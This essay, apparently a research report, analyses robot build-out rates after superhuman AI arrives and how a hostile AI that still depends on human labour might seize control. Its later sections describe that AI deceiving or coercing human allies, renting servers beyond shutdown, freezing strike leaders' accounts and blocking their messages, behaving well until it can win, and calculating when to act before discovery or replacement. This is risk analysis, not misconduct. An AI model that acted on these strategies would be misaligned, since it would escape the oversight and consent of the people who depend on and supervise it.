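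A later arrival also doesn't guarantee that the robot industry will have grown along the faster path. AI might arrive late because progress had slowed, in which case robots would probably have worse software and fewer buyers. An early arrival could instead make millions of people want a robot at once. The table is best read as a range of possible starting points, in which the growth rate and the arrival date are partly correlated.

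### How fast robots could build more robots

The number of robots currently grows slowly because people have to build them and most factories have little use for more. In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how the robot doubling time would change once AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies. They assume today's machines, run by cheap and abundant AI.

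Their preferred method asks how long factories need to produce as much value as their own equipment and buildings are worth:

Doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value produced per year

American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. (The note mistakenly gives both amounts in billions and inverts the formula, but neither error changes the result.) If new machines were used immediately to make more machines, the time would fall to about 1.4 years.

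Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for labour, since wages are very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. They think automated factories could more than offset this by running day and night. They also expect very capable AI management to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from about two years to a year or less.

The calculation treats a dollar's worth of one product as interchangeable with a dollar's worth of any other, but a bakery can't make machine tools. Turning bakeries into machine-tool factories would take time, and so would expanding the mines and power stations that supply those factories.

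The other estimate starts from the $100,000 humanoid that pays for itself in five months. That price assumes the maker can spread the cost of its factory over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and its annual cost would rise tenfold. Doubling every five months would also require building factories in weeks. With these corrections, the doubling time rises to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI might halve that time, so Davidson and Hadshar again settle on about a year or less, though they give this method less weight.

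For the real world, they expect initial doubling times of "a few years, rather than months or decades", which is more cautious than either estimate. That would still be shorter than the eight years implied by the growth of industrial robots in 2025.

Doublings could then get faster as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each. The next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each, so the number of robots would rise 512-fold in just over five years.

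If that pattern continued, the number would become infinite after six years, so it has to stop somewhere. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit. Rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions, and fruit fly populations in days. This shows that animals with brains can multiply that quickly, although they don't make steel or computer chips.

### Binder's input-output calculation

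Binder deals with the bakery problem by tracking what each industry has to buy from the others. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The American government compiles these tables by surveying businesses about their purchases. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs for each dollar of aluminium. Other tables record the machines and buildings each industry uses.

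The idea is easiest to see in an economy that makes only one good. Suppose that producing one unit a year uses up *a* units, including wear on machines, and needs *k* units of machines and buildings. Whatever is left can become new machines, so the economy's fastest possible growth rate is:

g = (1 − a) / k

If *a* and *k* are both 0.5, the economy doubles every year. If people consume half of what is left over, it grows by 50% a year instead. For an economy with many industries, the standard equation is x = Ax + gKx, where x lists each industry's output, A is a table of what each industry uses up, and K is a table of the equipment each industry needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate at which every industry gets what it needs.

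Binder applies this to 402 American industries, with robots and chips in place of workers. He uses tables from 2017, the most recent set, and assumes no new technology beyond the AI itself.

| Binder's case | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Economy already automated, nearly everything reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
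| No fossil fuels | closer to 2 years |
| First doubling, starting from today's economy | several years |

Today's economy grows much more slowly because it lacks the workers to staff many extra factories, so it has little reason to build them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces things that have worn out. Binder's automated economy could manufacture its workers, so it could put nearly all its output into growth.

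Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate, because they would be such a small share of total output. Mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would not slow growth much either. He expects a true shortage only of oil.

In 1945 Leontief used this method to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That was a much easier problem, because people ran all the factories in both years. An input-output table shows which machines and chemicals a chip plant buys, but not what its technicians know about using them. Binder gets around this by assuming that AI can do every cognitive job and can therefore learn to operate the equipment. If robot control is still weak when AI becomes superhuman at nearly everything else, his projected timeline starts later.

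### The first doubling

Yearly doubling describes the first few years poorly, because the economy has hardly any autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder models the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries. In this model, electricity production takes about four years to double, then two years to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

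Denain and Rivière reach somewhat lower numbers by looking at factories and parts. They assume that demand for capable robots jumps at the end of 2027 and estimate how many humanoids manufacturers could be making per year by the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would need unusual luck.

Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. China could open new ones in six to nine months if money were not a constraint, while most Western countries would need at least two years. Converting an American car factory takes six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which seems manageable for an industry expecting billions of customers.

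Parts may be harder to get than factories. The tightest constraint is the reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid needs six reducers of one common type. The world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if they were used for nothing else. Yearly tripling would give 36 million humanoids in 2032, which would need over 70 times as many of these reducers as the world makes now. However, making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision of chipmaking, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding.

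Governments can expand production much faster in an emergency. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane production rose from about 25% a year to 180% a year. Synthetic rubber production grew by an even larger percentage, but took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. A superhuman AI might therefore beat their schedule, though it would still have to wait for the first factories to be built.

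A simple calculation shows how much the starting number of robots matters compared with the doubling time. Suppose superhuman AI that can control robots well arrives at the end of 2030, and the world needs 500 million robots to replace its manufacturing workers. The starting numbers come from the doubling and tripling projections.

| Robot doubling time | Years from 1.6 million robots | Years from 6 million robots |
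|---|---|---|
| One year throughout | 8 | 6 |
| Two years throughout | 17 | 13 |
| One year, halving after every three doublings | 5 | 5 |
| Two years, halving after every three doublings | 10 | 9 |

Starting with nearly four times as many robots saves only about two doublings. Changing the doubling time by one year matters much more. The target of 500 million is arbitrary, and specialised machines working day and night could replace many more people per robot. But even on optimistic assumptions, people would do much of the world's physical work for several years after superhuman AI arrived.

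### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a faster build-out. In it, superintelligent AI designs robots faster than anyone can make them. The AI's developer converts car factories to robot production, and the United States and China set up special economic zones with few of the usual rules. Production of robots of all kinds heads towards a million a month.

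That would be 12 million a year, slightly above the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids three years after a jump in demand. But the scenario's total also includes vehicles and factory equipment, so it is more plausible than this comparison suggests. Its timing is more doubtful, because car plants already have buildings, workers and suppliers but don't have the millions of reducers the robots would need.

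The scenario's dates have since changed several times, though mostly the dates for software. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder, able to do the programming work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. One of its models, with inputs from the forecaster Eli Lifland, gave a median of 2027 in April 2025. An update the next month moved the median to 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052.

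In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that improvements to the model since April had made its median forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. The forecasts became earlier again a few months after that, when AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of how capable AI would need to be to fully automate coding.

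These revisions affect the lag even though none of them is a new estimate of how fast anyone could build robots. If superhuman AI arrived three years later and humanoid shipments doubled every year in the meantime, manufacturers would be shipping eight times as many humanoids when it arrived. A forecaster who moves only the software date later should therefore expect a slightly shorter lag.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree by decades

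In their discussion, Cotra and Lee gave forecasts for self-sufficient AI that barely overlap. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives.

Self-sufficient AI systems would have to keep the power on, repair their buildings and eventually replace every chip they run on. To grow, they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build data centres to hold them. People do many small jobs along the way, and a single job that no machine could do might stop the whole process.

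Tacit knowledge is one reason for the disagreement. Lee suspects that the world would need decades to restart its chip plants without the people who know how to run them, while Cotra expects companies to train AI on what those people know. Her answer depends on whether companies would profit from this, and Lee isn't sure they would. He assumes that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and that workers mainly fix the machines. Replacing the workers would save some salaries but might not produce more chips.

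Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, can supply. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, added that a shortage of trained people holds back efforts to build chip plants in America. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected the hard part might be moving expertise out of Taiwan rather than finding people to do the physical work.

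If he is right about that, it partly supports Cotra, because the harder it is to hire experts, the more a company would gain from an AI that had learned their skills. But this argument is strongest for chip plants and much weaker for the thousands of suppliers that make their valves, seals and chemicals. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover most of that work, just as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time. That depends on robots generalising as well as language models have, and there is still little evidence that they can.

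They also disagree about durability. Lee notes that a human body can work for 10 to 30 years in varied conditions, and that a cut finger heals. Engineers can build aeroplanes that outperform birds in many ways, but not one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks robots made of steel and plastic may be at a similar disadvantage to human hands.

Binder's calculation suggests that robots' short lifespans would matter less than Lee fears, provided other robots could repair them. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs roughly ten times as much per year of work, and Binder finds that a tenfold increase in robot costs would barely slow an automated economy. Short lifespans would be a serious obstacle if repairs needed people, because the machine economy could then grow only as fast as the supply of trained technicians. A robot that breaks every week but can be fixed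 by another robot is therefore better for self-sufficiency than one that lasts five years and then needs a human mechanic.

The remaining disagreement is whether AI would need robots of this kind. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can justify giving this a very low probability. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, but he thinks it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

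Bacteria are small machines that copy themselves in hours, so nothing in physics rules out Cotra's route. But their existence is little help in estimating how long it would take to design a self-copying machine that builds computer chips. The design time depends on how many experiments the AI would need and how long each took, and neither Cotra nor Lee has a good way to estimate that. Someone who thinks superhuman AI could skip most of the experiments should expect a much shorter lag than any of the robot calculations imply.

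Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to watch. Cotra wants to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make. She also wants someone to go through the AI supply chain, from chip plants to power stations, and record which tasks people still do. She would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics made little progress over the next couple of years. Lee would follow the cost of humanoids and how easy they are to repair. He pays special attention to humanoids because he expects specialised robots to keep needing people for the last few per cent of a job. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential.

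Lee also said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be evidence against his view. Shipments tripled in 2026, but most of the robots went to shows, laboratories and reception desks. Repeat orders from factories would be much better evidence, because a factory that buys a second batch after the first wears out has decided the robots were worth repairing and replacing.

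## What an AI could achieve while it still depends on human labour

Until robots can run power stations and chip plants and do the repairs, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its own electricity. This is a good reason to expect even a hostile AI to keep people alive until then, but a much weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge, because rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they rule.

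### What keeps an AI running

AI is far from self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, because people still do nearly all the physical work in the supply chain from quartz mines through chip plants to powered data centres. Every stage also needs machines, chemicals and spare parts from other suppliers.

How soon a break in this chain would hurt an AI depends on where it happened. Without electricity, the AI would stop almost at once. Without new chips, it could run for years on the ones it had, though it would lose computing power as they failed. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could also fit more copies on the same chips by condensing themselves into smaller models, though such improvements would eventually run out.

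She expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI is self-sufficient, because people still do odd jobs throughout the chain and it is unclear how hard those people would be to replace. An AI might be unsure too. A cautious one would keep people alive longer than it had to, but an overconfident one could destroy humanity and itself.

### How many people AI needs

Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed, but nobody has counted them. It would also be hard to decide whom to include. Clara Collier raised this problem when she asked how to separate the AI supply chain from the rest of the economy. For example, a chip-plant technician depends on food, transport and dental care, and the people who provide these depend on suppliers of their own.

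Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million human workers, 100,000 or 1,000. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to keep it running. An AI might be able to guard and feed a thousand people in one town, but it could hardly do that for ten million on several continents.

Secrets are also much easier to keep with fewer people. Suppose an AI needs a 90% chance that none of its human helpers reveals a secret. With 10 helpers, each can have about a 1% chance of revealing it. With 1,000 helpers, that chance has to be about one in 10,000, and with 10 million, about one in 100 million.

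However, most helpers would not need to know any secret. Tens of millions of people already sustain AI just by doing their jobs, and they could do the same for a hostile system without realising it. Needing many workers is an obstacle mainly for an AI that acts openly and whose workers would rather stop working than serve it.

If Lee is right, AI might go from needing a great many people to needing none, with little time in between when it needs only a few thousand. He doubts that the number could fall so low while robots still needed any human help, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. He also argues that if an AI needed only a thousand human-like bodies, it could use humanoid robots even if they broke down every week, by repeatedly repairing or replacing them.

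### Extinction and control

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at RAND, an American research institute, on whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It then looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, and found that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, and the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors.

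Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people

Shallow physical integration would make at least two of these harder to get: control over physical systems and the ability to carry on alone. The AI would need to carry on because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. The argument from dependence therefore applies even to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, since it would still have to keep running until the last survivors were dead.

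The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, replies that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace. The Observatory also criticises RAND for assuming that some steps would require capable robots, when an AI could hire or persuade people instead.

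The Dutch surrender is good evidence that gaining control takes far less killing than causing extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could have bombed another city. An AI without robots would have no army unless people fought for it, so the example doesn't explain how such an AI would gain control.

### Ruling through people

Cotra, who specialises in whether AI could take over the world, concedes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly do so and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They could also become self-sufficient later by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked.

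An AI that was deeply integrated into digital work could influence people in many ways through cognitive work alone. If it ran payments and payroll, it could pay loyal workers more and freeze the accounts of others. If it ran logistics, it could decide which towns received fuel first. It could choose what people heard if it controlled communications, and issue orders that looked like any other official instruction if it controlled administration.

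In a Cold Takes post, Holden Karnofsky describes how AI systems without bodies might recruit human allies through deception, threats, or promises of good treatment after the AIs win. The allies could rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters", where the systems could run without anyone shutting them down. Because people would officially own the property, the authorities may have trouble noticing the danger. Alternatively, the AI systems could take over a company's servers while appearing to do their assigned work.

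Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AI, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. Much of his scenario would still work with shallow physical integration, because an AI could earn money, rent servers, recruit allies and break into computer systems without any robots. The military parts would not work nearly as well, because his AI systems build military equipment with robots and may already operate drones. If people still did most physical work, the AI would have to persuade or trick them into making its weapons and perhaps into using them.

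An AI could also threaten cyberattacks or the release of a disease. But a cyberattack that brought down a power grid could cut off the AI's own data centres, and an epidemic could kill the technicians who maintained them. Its dependence on people would make its most destructive threats less credible. They could still work, since nuclear-armed states have benefited from threats that would be ruinous to carry out. Smaller threats, such as disabling one company's computers, would be more credible because carrying them out would do the AI almost no harm.

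### How well AI persuades people

The best recent evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

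AI was also better than human canvassers at getting people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI model or a canvasser recruited from a fundraising firm. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

AI's effect on opinions about political issues had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating about four and a half months later.

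An AI that relied on persuasion would therefore have to keep talking to people. One that ran a country's communications and administration could do this easily, but a hidden AI with a few rented servers would find it much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may depend on how often people converse with it. They add that a persuasive AI can't always reach its targets, because platforms check who their users are. Deep digital integration would weaken this obstacle, since an AI might then be doing the checking.

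AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. AI may therefore have little or no advantage over a skilled person in a spoken conversation, where listeners can't take in hundreds of words at once. But unlike a union leader or politician, it could match a skilled persuader in millions of simultaneous conversations.

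None of this shows that AI could persuade a power-station engineer to help it stay in control. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey, and they had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy. An engineer who knew what was at stake might refuse to have the conversation. The more relevant finding may be that participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. An AI might not need to persuade the engineer if it could mislead him about whose orders he was following.

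### Who could hold out longer

If people and an AI come to rely on each other, each can demand better terms by threatening to stop cooperating. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The side that would be in serious trouble sooner without the other is in the weaker position.

The times in the table are rough guesses for a world in which AI is deeply integrated into digital work and each loss happens without warning.

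| What one side withdraws | Time until serious trouble | What could extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power to data centres | Days | More fuel for backup generators |
| Staff at data centres that still have power | Months | Spare equipment |
| New chips | Years, though growth would slow much sooner | More efficient software |
| AI in hospitals | Hours to days | Paper records, and staff who can work without AI |
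| AI in payments | Hours to days | Cash, or shops that give credit |
| AI in food distribution | Days | Larger stocks and rationing |

There is some evidence that servers can run for a long time without people nearby. Microsoft sealed more than 800 servers in a steel container and left it on the seabed off Scotland for two years, and nearly all of them still worked at the end. But the container got its electricity by cable from a grid that people ran.

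If the guesses are roughly right, the people who control electricity have far more immediate leverage over an AI than the people who make its chips. A strike at a chip plant would barely affect an AI that was already running, while hospitals and shops could be in trouble within days of losing AI. Disconnecting data centres from the grid would put the AI and the people who rely on it under pressure at about the same time.

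The balance of power would probably shift towards people if they got through the first few weeks. Shops could take cash, hospitals could hire clerks, and lorry drivers could telephone warehouses, while the AI would still need people for physical work. How well people coped would depend on whether anyone still knew how to do the AI's work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace. If no company had trained a bookkeeper for twenty years, returning to manual bookkeeping might take months.

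How precisely each side could target the other also matters. If power-station workers walked out, they would cut off hospitals and their own homes along with the data centres. Grid operators could avoid this by disconnecting only the data centres. An AI that stopped all payments would hurt the technicians it needed, but it could freeze one strike leader's account with almost no harm to itself. People would have trouble targeting the AI this precisely, because it could run copies in many data centres and survive the loss of one.

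Recent disputes at Samsung Electronics, a South Korean company and the world's largest maker of a common type of memory chip, show how much the outcome of a labour dispute depends on which side can hold out longer. Jacobs, in *Samsung workers threaten strike, demand share of $38 billion AI memory windfall*, reports that the company's first strike, in 2024, lasted 25 days and ended partly because many workers could no longer afford to stay out. In May 2026, when AI companies badly needed memory chips, nearly 48,000 workers threatened to walk out for 18 days. Liu and Seo (2026), in *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*, report that the unions reached a tentative deal hours before the strike was due to start. Samsung agreed to remove its cap on bonuses and to set aside 10.5% of the chip division's profits to pay for them.

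The workers got this without being able to stop anyone's AI. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *What are Samsung union workers demanding* (2026) estimated the strike would have disrupted 3% to 4% of the world's supply of Samsung's main type of memory chip. Their leverage came from the profits Samsung would have lost in a shortage. An AI that cared mainly about surviving rather than growing quickly would have had much less reason to give in.

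### Why workers would have to act together

One technician who refuses to maintain an AI's data centre loses a wage, and somebody else takes the shift. The refusal only hurts the AI if enough others refuse too. Replacements would be easier to find if the AI directed them through cameras and earpieces, because they would need less training.

Suppose a power station has 100 workers and needs at least 60 to run, so a strike shuts it down only if at least 41 walk out. The table shows the chance of that if each worker decides independently.

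| Chance that each worker walks out | Chance that at least 41 do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 46% |
| 30% | 1% |

An AI could prevent this strike by making each worker somewhat less willing to walk out, without winning over the whole workforce. Real workers don't decide independently, because they watch one another and can agree to act together. A union helps them coordinate, since nobody wants to walk out alone.

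Unions can be fragile even after they succeed. *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) reports that the union's membership fell sharply after the negotiations. Three months later, the union was still trying to win over staff in the non-memory chip divisions (Lee Gwang-young, 2026, *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback*). Earlier in the talks, Samsung had offered memory workers bonuses above those at its rival SK Hynix, which it put at 607% of annual salary for some staff, but had offered workers in its logic-chip businesses 50% to 100%. An AI employer could divide workers much more finely by making each of them a different private offer.

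Courts can also limit a strike. A South Korean court ruled that some of Samsung's facilities had to keep essential staff during the walkout, and Reuters reports that the company put the number at 7,087 workers. That is about 15% of those who planned to strike. The ruling suggests that a chip plant can't safely be left empty, which is evidence of the workers' importance. But it also shows that a government can require people to keep a plant in working order, and an AI that directed the government could require the same of the people who maintained its data centres.

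A small group can have a lot of leverage if many others depend on its work. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that a strike by the union for the country's concrete transport workers disrupted the construction of chip plants in June 2026. A few thousand grid operators might likewise have more leverage than millions of builders. They would also be easier for an AI to identify, pay well and watch.

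People would need a way to organise that the AI didn't control. If it ran their phones and messaging services, it could read their plans or secretly block their messages. The crew of one power station could meet in person, but crews in twenty countries would have to rely on those services to coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government.

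### What dependence guarantees

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people because they depend on them. Governments extended education and political rights, for example, partly because they wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders.

The paper compares a state funded by taxes on AI profits with one funded by oil revenue. Oil-funded governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the oil money to keep elites and the military loyal.

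With shallow physical integration, people would lose only part of this influence. The government would no longer need the skills of most accountants and lawyers, or the taxes they pay, but it would still need mechanics, nurses and soldiers. Soldiers might matter most, because a government without robot troops can't put down a revolt if its human troops refuse to fight. If AI replaced soldiers before it replaced mechanics, people could lose much of their political influence while the economy still depended on their work.

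People whose labour is needed have a good chance of being kept alive and fit to work, but they gain political influence only if they can refuse to work. Slave plantations depended entirely on the labour of people who had no rights, and several oil-rich states depend on migrant workers who can't vote. Refusing is much harder for someone who can't leave, organise or feed a family without the employer's permission. An AI that depended on human labour might therefore try to take away people's ability to refuse before it tried to do without them.

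### Whether an AI would need a larger lead in intelligence

If deeper integration lets an AI take control with a smaller lead in intelligence, shallow physical integration should mean it needs a larger one. How much larger depends on what the AI is trying to do.

| What the AI tries to do | What it needs from people | How much shallow physical integration hinders it |
|---|---|---|
| Run copies that nobody can easily shut down | Rented servers and a few helpers, who may not know whom they work for | Very little |
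| Govern through existing institutions | Continued work from millions of people, including police and soldiers | Moderately |
| Seize power by force | People who make and use its weapons | A great deal |
| Kill everyone and keep running | Nothing, so it must already be self-sufficient | Completely, until machines can replace people |

An AI that governed through institutions would mostly need social skills. It would have to know whom to pay, whom to frighten and which officials would obey without asking questions. This is cognitive work, and superhuman AI would by definition be better at nearly all of it than any person. People of ordinary intelligence have taken over countries, so an AI wouldn't need to be far more intelligent than people to do it. But those people usually had soldiers or a political movement behind them, and an AI would have to find a substitute.

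Deep digital integration would provide part of that substitute, because an AI that already ran payroll and issued instructions for a ministry would not have to build an organisation from nothing. The extra lead an AI needs when physical integration is shallow should therefore be much smaller in an economy with deep digital integration than in one where AI exists only in a few laboratories.

Some people think the lack of robots would hardly slow a superintelligence. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation. A superintelligence could do the same more easily because it would start with humanity's existing industry. It could use today's robots to build better robot factories, and today's laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it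 no longer needed people.

This is a strong argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI would eventually become self-sufficient, but a weaker one about how quickly, because humans needed many thousands of years and most existing robots are arms that do one job in one place. While physical integration is shallow, an AI that takes control of a factory must also get its workers to keep coming in. An AI far more intelligent than people might manage that without difficulty, but one only slightly better than the best human managers and politicians could easily fail.

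### Waiting or acting early

An AI that expected people to build more robots every year would have a reason to wait before trying to take over. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that by the time AI production works better without people, every country will rely on an entirely automated military and AI could take over trivially. The AI would not have to plot to get these machines, because companies and governments would already have supplied them.

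Waiting also has risks for the AI, because its developer might discover its goals or replace it with a system that has different ones. Suppose it has a 20% chance of taking control today and would have a 40% chance in two years, once people had installed more robots. If the risk of discovery or replacement is 15% a year, its chance after waiting is 0.85<sup>2</sup> × 40%, or about 29%, so it does better to wait. If the risk is 35% a year, that chance falls to about 17%, so it does better to act now.

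An AI could face a high risk of being replaced, since AI companies now release new leading models every few months. This might not worry an AI that expected its successor to share its goals. If it expected the successor to have different goals, it might act early, in which case it would probably fail, or it might decide that a failed attempt would be worse than continuing to cooperate. An early failure would at least warn people while AI still needed them.

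Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave well most of the time until they have a real chance of winning, much as people who want to overthrow a government avoid isolated attacks before then. There might be scattered incidents, but he doubts they would make the world stop using AI. If he is right, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that AI systems were safe, especially while their dependence on people gave them an obvious reason to behave.

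Cotra suggests watching for signs that an AI is trying to become more self-sufficient. This is harder because people already want robots for ordinary reasons. An AI adviser that recommended a new robot factory could be trying to escape its dependence on people, or it could be giving its employer good advice. Servers or factories whose real owner nobody could identify would be a clearer warning.

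## Countries that lead in AI and countries that lead in manufacturing

An AI that depends on human labour also depends on factories, and many of those factories may be in countries that didn't develop the AI. This would hardly matter if superhuman AI could build its own machines within months. But if building them takes years, a rival with more factories has time to obtain similar AI and put its factories to use.

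### What each country leads in

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The United States came second with almost 38,500, about a ninth as many.

China has about 2 million industrial robots in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Control Design, a trade publication, puts this at five times the American total. But American manufacturers have more robots per worker, with 307 for every 10,000 employees compared with 166 in China, according to the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). These figures imply that China has about nine times as many manufacturing workers, so an AI there would have far more people to direct before robots became plentiful.

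Chinese brands' share of China's robot market rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, then slipped to 55% in 2025. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that foreign suppliers' sales in China grew by 27% in 2025, against 15% for Chinese brands.

Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global figures reported by WAM. Few of those robots do factory work, so the figure is better evidence that China can build robots in large numbers than that its factories are more productive than other countries'.

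The American lead in AI models looks less secure. In July 2026, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI topped a popular coding benchmark with its Kimi K3 model, Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead", which Faster, Please! discusses in *FP! Week In Review #41*. One benchmark is weak evidence that the whole lead has gone. But Kimi K3 is also cheaper than its rivals and open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own computers.

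Neither the United States nor China controls production of the chips used for advanced AI. TSMC makes most of the best ones in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that no country could make semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The American lead in models therefore depends on other countries' factories. China has the same problem, and American export controls on AI chips make it worse.

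### Whether the AI leader could catch up in production

Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to come first and factories to follow quickly. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are trying to automate AI research first, so when AI became superintelligent, most people would still be doing their jobs much as they do today. Its owner would then convert car factories to make robots, as in AI 2027, and hire millions of people to work under AI direction until there were enough robots.

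In that scenario, the transformation takes about a year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues started from the speed of wartime industrial expansions and guessed that superintelligence could manage one about five times faster. Kokotajlo reasons that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, people have not reached the limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Differences between managers suggest that better planning would save time, but they don't show how much of the remaining time is spent waiting for concrete to cure or machine tools to arrive, which no manager has been able to avoid.

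Kokotajlo also mentions Ukraine, which produces several million drones a year, up from what he guesses was only a few hundred at the start of the war. This shows how fast a determined country can expand production of a small machine. But Ukraine could import motors and batteries, many of them from China. The United States could not count on Chinese parts if it were building robots to overtake China.

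A country that leads in AI might benefit sooner from using AI to direct human workers than from building new factories. If this tripled American physical output, as Forethought's more cautious estimate implies, the United States would match a rival that had started with three times its output. The advantage would last only until the rival also had AI that could direct its workers.

### Whether the manufacturing leader could use later or copied AI

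Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, both researchers at Forethought, consider the opposite outcome in an episode of its podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* They ask whether an authoritarian country could fail to reach human-level AI first but still become the dominant industrial power.

A country that leads in manufacturing could overtake the leader in AI if it obtained or copied the leader's AI before the leader had built many machines. Davidson notes that a rival can train its own models on the answers of any model a company sells access to, and can take apart a robot or chip to learn how it works. Announcements can also help rivals. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

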